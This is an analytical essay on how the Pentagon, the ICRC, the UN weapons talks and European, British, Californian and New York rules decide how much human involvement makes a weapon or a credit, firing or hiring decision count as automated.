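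The words "once activated" and "further" allow for a human at the start. A person can plan the mission, choose the area and launch the weapon, and it is still autonomous if it then finds and attacks targets alone. The word "can" refers to capability, so a weapon that could do all this by itself is autonomous even while a person watches it, ready to override it. The definition expressly includes such "operator-supervised" weapons. Uber's argument that its cars weren't autonomous because someone was monitoring them would fail under this definition.

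The directive contrasts these with semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. This definition depends on intent rather than capability, so a weapon that can choose targets alone seems to fit both definitions if its owners intend to use it only on targets a person has chosen.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can step in. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator has to make the final decision on each target. If so, the Altius could be autonomous but is semi-autonomous in practice because its makers and users have chosen to run it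 that way.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A programme manager who wants to avoid the delay therefore has a reason to write "the operator approves each target" into the manual. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exempt categories without approval, but the ability to attack alone may still be in the software, and switching it on in wartime could be as simple as changing a setting.

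### What "select" and "engage" leave open

The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". But a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected ones and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. If a screen shows one candidate at a time and the operator approves each within a second, the operator has arguably selected every target, in much the same sense that the user who approved two hundred unread commands had intervened two hundred times.

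The operator doesn't need to pick out each tank or aircraft, because the directive also accepts a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class or type, such as one model of tank, doesn't count. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation it spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the drones might search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. The commander selected those tanks in a sense, but the drones have to identify them. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous.

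The directive's glossary doesn't define "engage", which could mean launching a weapon or attacking a particular object. With a rifle these happen at nearly the same time, but a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one, may attack hours after launch. If launching it counts as engaging, a human did the engaging and the drone is only a projectile. Other parts of the directive make this reading unlikely. They require weapons to "complete engagements" within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if they can't, to end the engagement or ask the operator for more input. An engagement therefore seems to continue after launch.

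The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that, from the early 1990s, could find enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them. If an operator launches one to patrol a stretch of coast and attack any radar that starts transmitting, the operator has chosen only a type of target. The Harpy selects the individual radar, so it is autonomous. If reconnaissance has instead found a single air-defence battery with three radars, and the operator sends the same Harpy to attack that battery, the three radars are probably a specific target group. That would make the weapon semi-autonomous on this mission, even though its hardware is the same.

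Outsiders usually can't tell whether a weapon or its operator selected the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Without a data link, nobody could have intervened at the end, but somebody might have selected the target before the link was lost.

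Missile defence is easier to classify. On its automatic setting, a warship's defence system detects objects that move like incoming missiles and shoots at them, often with only seconds to spare. It selects and engages targets, so it is autonomous even if the crew can stop it. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers, and if their targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. A piloted aircraft is presumably materiel, although destroying it would probably kill the pilot.

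Defining autonomy broadly and then listing exceptions is a sensible way to avoid restricting harmless devices, such as the thermostat caught by the council's rule. Missile defence can be classed as autonomous and still be used. However, the exemption depends on the operator being able to stop the system before it does "unacceptable" damage, which would be hard for a sailor facing thirty missiles at once.

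### How much judgment is appropriate

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't forbid a weapon just because it is classified as autonomous.

The Pentagon directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, though people often think it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing this nonexistent requirement. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reads the directive the same way. On this reading, a human has to assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

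In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier, and the new version says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but the directive doesn't require that practice to continue.

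The directive doesn't define "appropriate" either. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. There is a good case for this, because a planner with a week to prepare a strike can examine each building, while requiring a missile-defence crew to approve every shot could make the system useless. Other clauses narrow the possibilities somewhat by requiring that trained operators can understand the controls and know what the weapon will do and how to turn it off. Launching a Harpy for an hour over open sea where only warships use radar would probably satisfy the directive, but leaving one over a city for a day probably wouldn't.

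But those are guesses, and the directive gives outsiders little help in checking them. Courts clarify a vague standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" by publishing decisions about particular drivers. Pentagon officials apply the directive's standard in internal reviews, so the meaning of "appropriate" may be getting clearer inside the Pentagon without outsiders knowing. Approval also rests partly on predictions about how people will use the weapon, because the duty is to *allow* judgment, and a commander could ignore an excellent display. The directive covers that case separately by requiring commanders to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

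### Three other ways to draw the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. "Apply force" is slightly clearer than the Pentagon's "engage", because launching a drone that circles overhead doesn't yet apply force to anything. The ICRC is concerned that the user may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

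This definition is broad enough to include devices as simple as a landmine, which explodes when something presses on it, without anyone's approval. The Pentagon excludes mines from its directive, but the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable weapons. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that the ICRC includes both anti-personnel mines and new AI-equipped systems in this category. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", which are military in themselves, such as tanks or radars, unlike a school that soldiers have occupied.

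Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, told Le Monde that ships' missile-defence systems have operated autonomously for decades, far from civilians and within the laws of war. So the ICRC, like the Pentagon, starts with a broad definition and then treats different weapons differently. They disagree about what should happen to weapons that meet the definition.

The United Kingdom used to define autonomy much more narrowly. Ministry of Defence doctrine described an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and work out how to achieve the desired result. It classed a machine that followed its programming, however complicated, as "automated". Under that definition, a Harpy would be automated because it reacts to a radar signal without understanding the purpose of the attack. Missile defence systems would be automated too.

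Under that definition, a government could promise not to build autonomous weapons and give up almost nothing. It could also keep using established systems without worrying about a future treaty. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of other governments. The definition does capture something the others miss, the choice of how to carry out a vague order, but even there it now gives odd results. A language model that turns a plain-English order into a plan arguably meets part of the old British test, while a munition used since the 1990s to seek out radars still doesn't.

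Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It sets a condition that a weapon and its use must meet, but doesn't by itself define which weapons are autonomous. A homing missile might meet the condition if the person firing it knows what it will hit. A drone that needs an operator's permission to strike could fail it if the operator has two seconds to decide and a blurred picture. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't meaningfully control.

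| Test | Harpy looking for any radar | Ship's missile defence on automatic | Drone that asks before each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Autonomous | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Semi-autonomous if it is intended only to be used that way |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Former UK doctrine | Automated | Automated | Not autonomous |
| Meaningful human control | Depends on the limits on area and time | Probably met at sea, far from civilians | Met if the operator has time and information |

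"Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", so the more important difference is between "control" and "judgment". A commander can exercise all the necessary judgment before launch, whereas "control" implies that someone can still affect the weapon afterwards, though not all supporters of the term insist on that. States developing these weapons have a reason to prefer "judgment", because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a rule requiring control throughout the flight would ban the feature that lets the drone carry on. A state that expects to be attacked with such weapons will probably see the same feature as a reason for the rule.

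### The Geneva talks

These disagreements have all come up at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols limit weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair revised during the discussions.

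By December 2025 the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group accepted this wording provisionally, and no part of the text would be final until all of it was agreed. "Functionally integrated" is useful because the sensor, the software and the launcher may be miles apart. Just Security warns that autonomy could in future lie in a network of connected platforms, which a definition focused on the individual weapon might miss.

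Adding "identify" may be less helpful. Suppose an analyst marks forty vehicles across a province as hostile, and a drone later chooses which to attack. A government could argue that the drone did not identify the target because the analyst had. That argument would be harder to make under the Pentagon's definition, which has only "select" and "engage".

The draft's wording on human involvement, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", combined the terms each side preferred. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025. Including "control" alongside "judgment" looks like a gain for the campaigners, but "context-appropriate" brings back the flexibility that the Americans wanted from "appropriate".

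The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). Shortly before, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft report's description of these weapons "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. The countries agreed on the terms "control" and "human judgment", but Turkey's delegate said, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that these terms created no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct control.

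In November, governments had to decide what to do with the text at the convention's Seventh Review Conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026, and most governments seemed to agree. On 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly had backed a resolution to negotiate rules, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, according to Clubic. Midway through the conference, 98 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

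The consensus rule made these majorities much less useful. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and optional parts.

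Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates announced a compromise. They will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The instrument may be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

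A pessimistic view of the talks seems fair. The expert group found wording on the definition that all the parties could accept, which was a real advance after so many years, but it did so "without prejudging" whether the result would bind anyone. Governments can be relaxed about a definition while it has no consequences, and some may start arguing about the word "identify" again once it does.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

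While diplomats were arguing over a treaty, a similar dispute began over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was then used for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Claude was also used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

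Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using Claude. Officials worried that the company might start objecting to particular operations, and the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow their systems to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to relax its usage policy but still excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might be critical to national defence but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

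On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar the department's contractors and suppliers from working with Anthropic. Nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mostly about what the Pentagon might do later.

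It isn't clear how much Anthropic's exclusion covered, because the directive has no category called "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no human in the loop and contrasts them with supervised ones, but the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. Anthropic would have allowed Claude to run a weapon that a person could stop if the exclusion followed the Congressional Research Service's usage, but not if it followed the directive's. Under either definition, it is unclear whether Claude could draw up a list of targets for somebody else's autonomous weapon.

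OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. The part it published permits use for all lawful purposes, but prohibits using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites the 2023 directive's testing requirements for such weapons.

This sounds close to what Anthropic wanted, but a lot depends on the word "requires". The directive requires human *judgment*, which the Congressional Research Service says is different from manual control. Department policy may therefore not require human control of a weapon approved as autonomous, in which case the exclusion would not apply to it. The exclusion would have more effect on semi-autonomous weapons, for which the directive requires "operator control" over the selection of targets. OpenAI has also argued that naming today's rules in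 the contract protects it if the rules change. That argument is more convincing for the clause that cites the directive by date than for the one that refers to whatever policy requires.

### The January memo

If OpenAI's protection depends on the directive, it matters whether the directive still requires human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" this requirement, but cites no wording from the memo that repeals it. It argues that the memo's push for rapid adoption and "Military AI Dominance" would go against the requirement.

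The claim looks wrong. In April the Congressional Research Service still described the duty as a requirement. It also noted that, since late 2023, the law has required the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and it mentioned no such notice. In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and Just Security's analysis of that order treats the judgment standard as current policy.

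Human Rights Watch has a better point about enforcement, which is that the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". In that review, officials verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment. A waiver leaves that requirement in force but removes the main check on whether a weapon meets it. A department told to move fast could use the waiver more often without changing the standard.

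### Who should decide what the words mean

The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a private company should not write military policy, because voters cannot remove the head of a software firm as they can a president. Officers also can't plan an operation if they have to check whether each supplier shares their definition of autonomy, and four suppliers with four definitions would be hard to manage even in peacetime. The directive at least gives everyone the same text, and it comes with legal review and a duty to tell Congress when the text changes. A badly worded exclusion might also rule out a system like missile defence, which even the ICRC accepts.

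Anthropic's best reply is that it was describing the limits of its own product. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail above a certain speed doesn't have to sell them for racing, even if racing is legal. Restricting the Pentagon to lawful uses also offers less protection than it seems to, because Congress hasn't legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models, and the detailed rules on autonomous weapons are mostly the Pentagon's own. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore lets the customer set the limits and change them later, whereas an exclusion written into the contract can change only if both sides agree.

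Both arguments seem sound to me, though neither justifies everything that followed. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic. Anthropic's argument would have been stronger if the company had specified whether its exclusion covered supervised weapons.

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused its request for a stay on 8 April. The Congressional Research Service's 21 April update says the refusal undid the injunction. That may be too strong, since the Washington court was considering a separate petition and doesn't hear appeals from California. Both rulings were provisional. The lawsuits are about what the government did to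 the company, so they could easily end without a judge deciding what a fully autonomous weapon is.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might write the directive's requirements into law or restrict funding for particular military uses of AI. A statute would stop the Pentagon from changing the definition on its own, and a supplier that accepted all lawful uses would know what it was agreeing to. Legislators would still have to decide how far a tank formation can spread out before it no longer counts as a specific target group, or leave that decision to the officers who send the drones.

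## How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule: credit scores and hiring tools

Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone's status can depend on whether an operator chose its target. Human involvement also matters under European data protection law, in decisions about loans, jobs and online accounts. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

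Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits a company from leaving such a decision entirely to software unless it needs to do so to make or carry out a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human takes part before it is made, but not merely because a human hears a complaint afterwards.

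Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a loophole for token human review. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and an employee clicks "confirm" four seconds later, the applicant seems to lose the rule's protections. In Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, barristers describe the word "solely" as a long-standing concern. Wilson and colleagues expect that the vast majority of AI systems in use fall outside the rule.

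Regulators tried to close the loophole with guidelines. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised the British and European guidance in 2019, saying that reviewers must actively check the software's recommendation, not just as a token gesture, and should not "routinely" apply it. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and a bank can't work out from "routinely" how many refusals an employee may confirm in a row.

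### The credit score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it had used or how much each one counted. SCHUFA also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

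OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her request, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ the explanation required for an automated decision, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

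The Court of Justice said that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the court thought this broad enough to include a calculated score. It dealt with "solely" in one paragraph, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people and the question referred to the court already described the scoring as automated. The court found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

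The court interpreted "decision" broadly and left the meaning of "solely" almost unchanged. It found that a decision had already been made at SCHUFA, so nothing a bank clerk did later could make that decision less automated. The court did not need to settle whether the lender's own refusal was also solely automated, and it left that question open. The ruling therefore does not establish that a clerk's signature doesn't count as human involvement.

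The court read "decision" this broadly because of Article 22's purpose, which judges interpreting EU law must consider along with a provision's wording and context. The article is meant to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. If a score counted only as preparation for somebody else's decision, companies could avoid the article by dividing the work between them. Fuller also argued for reading rules by their purpose. The judges had to guess less about purpose here than they would for a silent scooter in the park, because the GDPR's preamble describes the risks and gives refused credit as an example.

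The meaning of "draws strongly" is much less settled. According to an analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023), the classification of the score depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If banks refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, SCHUFA is clearly taking decisions, but if they refuse 60, it is hard to say, because the judgment gives no figure. The finding also concerns only low scores. A good score might not be enough to get a loan, since the bank may still ask about the applicant's income.

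SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on its customers. It could sell the same score to one bank that follows it almost every time and to another that treats it as one of ten factors. The same might apply to a firm that sells employers scores for job applicants. If employers follow its scores as closely as the German banks followed SCHUFA's, the firm is arguably taking decisions about the applicants itself.

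Although the score counted as a decision, it could still be legal under an exception. The Wiesbaden court thought the only exception available to SCHUFA was a provision of German law on credit scoring. It had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the provision was valid, and added that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition in Article 22 if it had no valid legal basis.

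### What Uber's reviewers did

In the German case, one company produced the score and another dealt with the applicant. A ride-hailing company does both, so a court can't avoid examining its staff's role by finding that another company had already made the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three such cases in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*, four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts. In the other two cases, one group of drivers sought data from Uber and another sought data from its competitor Ola.

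The drivers had already partly won against Ola in a lower court. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported their lawyer's view that this was the first time a court had found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22. The appeal court went further, holding that both companies' systems for assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud included automated decisions. The companies would have struggled to claim that a person took part in most of these, since nobody could price every ride by hand.

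Deactivation was a harder question, because Uber had a "Risk team" that dealt with suspected fraud. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that the court nevertheless found that Uber had based the deactivations solely on automated decision-making. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of an Uber appeal ruling that month, reports instead that every case involved meaningful human intervention. The first account is much more likely to be right, because the Resource Centre's report agrees with it and the second may be repeating a lower court's finding. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had disobeyed the April ruling and ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

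WageIndicator's summary notes a lack of examples, or even numbers, of cases in which the Risk team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and then based its decision on the conversation. If this counted against Uber, a company can't take its decisions outside Article 22 just by having a review team; it also needs evidence of what the team did in particular cases. Uber also couldn't withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions on the grounds of trade secrecy, the reason SCHUFA had given OQ.

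### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The relevant section came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

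The Act doesn't define "meaningful", a term that was much disputed in the talks on autonomous weapons. Instead, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. This power should help the law deal with new kinds of token review, but it also lets a government narrow the rule without passing another Act.

The same section contains a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence officer who could have rejected the software's answer would therefore take the decision outside the rule even without opening the file. A hiring manager would have to be meaningfully involved. Because Parliament wrote both tests into one section, it very probably meant "meaningful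 involvement" to require more than an opportunity to intervene.

The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains how the ICO interprets the main test. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the result, and should have the authority and discretion to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and has to take the relevant data into account. This applies to each decision about each person. Checking a sample isn't enough, because people outside the sample get no human involvement.

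Under the guidance, designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions, and neither does reviewing a decision after the company has acted on it. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and the HR manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's review counts as meaningful involvement, even though the evidence came from a machine.

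Some automated steps don't count as decisions. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, a human made the decision and the software only applied it. It is harder to say the same of a hiring system that rejects everyone who scores below 60, even if a manager set that rule, because producing the score involves evaluating personal information. In the ICO's view, that evaluation is usually what makes something a decision.

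For now, all of this is only the regulator's interpretation. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm expects a later code on AI to carry more weight because courts would have to take it into account.

### What British employers were doing

The ICO also looked at how the test applied in practice through discussions with more than thirty employers that use automated recruitment tools, and published the results in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Many of these tools produce a "fit" score from an applicant's written answers or skills tests. Most of the employers told the ICO that the scores only supported decisions, because a manager looked at them on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage.

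The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the report, disagrees with them. The evidence suggested that managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest. In the ICO's case study, a manager sees every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. She was trained to review everyone, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received solely automated decisions.

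Each decision therefore has to be classified separately. A manager using the same software can be meaningfully involved in deciding one application and not the next. The SAE levels, by contrast, classify a feature by what its maker designed it to do. The ICO had noted earlier that many suppliers neither designed nor marketed their tools for making decisions, but employers were using them that way anyway.

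Thirty-odd employers is a small sample and may not be typical, but the ICO had no obvious reason to choose careless ones. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The employers' mistake is easy to understand, because a manager who clicked "reject" two thousand times will remember making those decisions.

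The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in every decision or accept that the decisions are automated and provide safeguards. Those safeguards now require the employer to tell candidates about the decision, let them comment on it, give them access to a human and allow them to contest it. Suppose, for illustration, that an employer has 2,000 applicants and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing everyone would take 100 hours. If software made the decisions and 40 people objected, reviewing their cases for fifteen minutes each would take ten hours. Many employers would probably choose the second option once they understood it.

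Parliament changed the rule along with the definition. The old Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new law generally allows them if the company provides the safeguards, and keeps the tighter restrictions mainly for especially sensitive data, such as information about a person's health. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that this removed the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is used. That seems right. The new definition makes it harder for a company to claim that a human was meaningfully involved in a decision, but the company also has less reason to deny that the decision was automated.

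### California's three conditions

California took longer to settle how much human involvement would take a decision outside its rule. The first draft of the state privacy regulator's rules for "automated decisionmaking technology" covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human's decision. The draft gave the example of a score that a human reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, noted that the score only had to be one primary factor among several. A recruiter who carefully weighed a fit score against a CV and an interview could still have been using regulated technology.

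Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the California Privacy Protection Agency was turning a privacy law into general AI regulation. It wanted the right to opt out limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency largely agreed to this limit. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which now means using the software's output to make a decision without human involvement.

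A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The law firm Kegler Brown explains that a business is using regulated technology if it misses any of these conditions. An employee who clicks "confirm" after four seconds would not count because she hasn't analysed anything, and neither would a junior recruiter who studies every file but can't overrule the software.

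These conditions are more definite than "meaningful", and a company can train its staff and design its screens to meet them. However, they mostly cover the person and the work, and little of the software's influence. A recruiter who understands the score, reads every CV and is free to disagree could follow the score in 999 cases out of 1,000 and still count as involved.

The regulator said it was concentrating for now on a "higher-risk" use, wanted to make the rules simpler for businesses and closer to those elsewhere, and might revisit the definition later. The first reason is less convincing than the other reasons, which are sensible, because a person who only seems to be involved can make a risky system look safe, as the British employers found. In the same revision, the regulator deleted a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement from its rules on risk assessments.

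California gave final approval to its rules on automated decision-making technology on 23 September 2025, according to Hooper Lundy's *CPPA Agency Finalizes New CCPA Regulations on ADMT*, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, employment or healthcare, will have to tell people beforehand, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

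### New York City's weighting test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit of the tools and to notify candidates. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretion. In ordinary English, "substantially assist" would probably include a fit score that saves a recruiter most of her reading, even if she gives more weight to the interview.

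The city's rules define the phrase more narrowly. According to SHRM, a tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person. The law can therefore cover a tool even when a recruiter is fully involved, which isn't the case in California. A tool that helps a great deal can also fall outside the law because another factor counts for more.

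Here is how the British, Californian and New York tests seem to apply to the same hiring tool. The classifications are inferences from the tests' wording, since no court has ruled on these examples.

| What the recruiter does | United Kingdom | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at a low score and rejects | Solely automated | Covered | Covered, since only the score counted |
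| Reads the score and CV, can overrule, but gives the score most weight | Probably not solely automated | Not covered | Covered |
| Reads everything but has no authority to change the result | Solely automated | Covered | Depends on how much weight the score had |
| Gives the score, CV and interview equal weight | Not solely automated | Not covered | Not covered |

An employer can change the result of the weighting test by changing how it groups the factors. Suppose it gives the software's score 30 per cent of the total, the interview 25, the CV 25 and a written test 20. The score is the heaviest factor, so the law covers the tool. If the employer combines the interview and the CV into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 50 per cent, the law no longer covers the tool, although it has the same influence on who gets the job.

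Many employers don't use percentages. A recruiter who reads a score and then a CV may not know which affected her more, and an outsider won't know either. The score's influence can also differ between stages of hiring. If the software removes four-fifths of the applicants before anybody reads a CV, the score is the only factor for those people, even if it hardly matters in choosing between the finalists. An employer that considers only the final choice could decide in good faith that the law doesn't apply.

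### Why a missing audit proves so little

No official classifies the tool before the employer starts using it, so the employer is the first to judge whether the rule applies. An employer that concludes it doesn't apply doesn't have to publish that conclusion or its reasons. Anyone who searches employers' websites for audits can therefore count the posted ones but can't tell why other employers haven't posted any.

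If an employer has no audit on its website, the site doesn't show why. The employer might not use such software. It might use some but correctly conclude that its recruiters give more weight to other things. It might have reached that conclusion wrongly, like the British employers who believed their managers were making the decisions. Or it might know that the law applies and be ignoring it.

Suppose a researcher checks 100 employers and finds five audits. If only those five use covered tools, every employer is obeying the law. If 50 use them, 45 are breaking it and the compliance rate is 10 per cent. The rate is the number of audits divided by the number of employers with covered tools, and the researcher knows only the first number. Checking a thousand employers wouldn't help, because the researcher still wouldn't know how many of them use covered tools.

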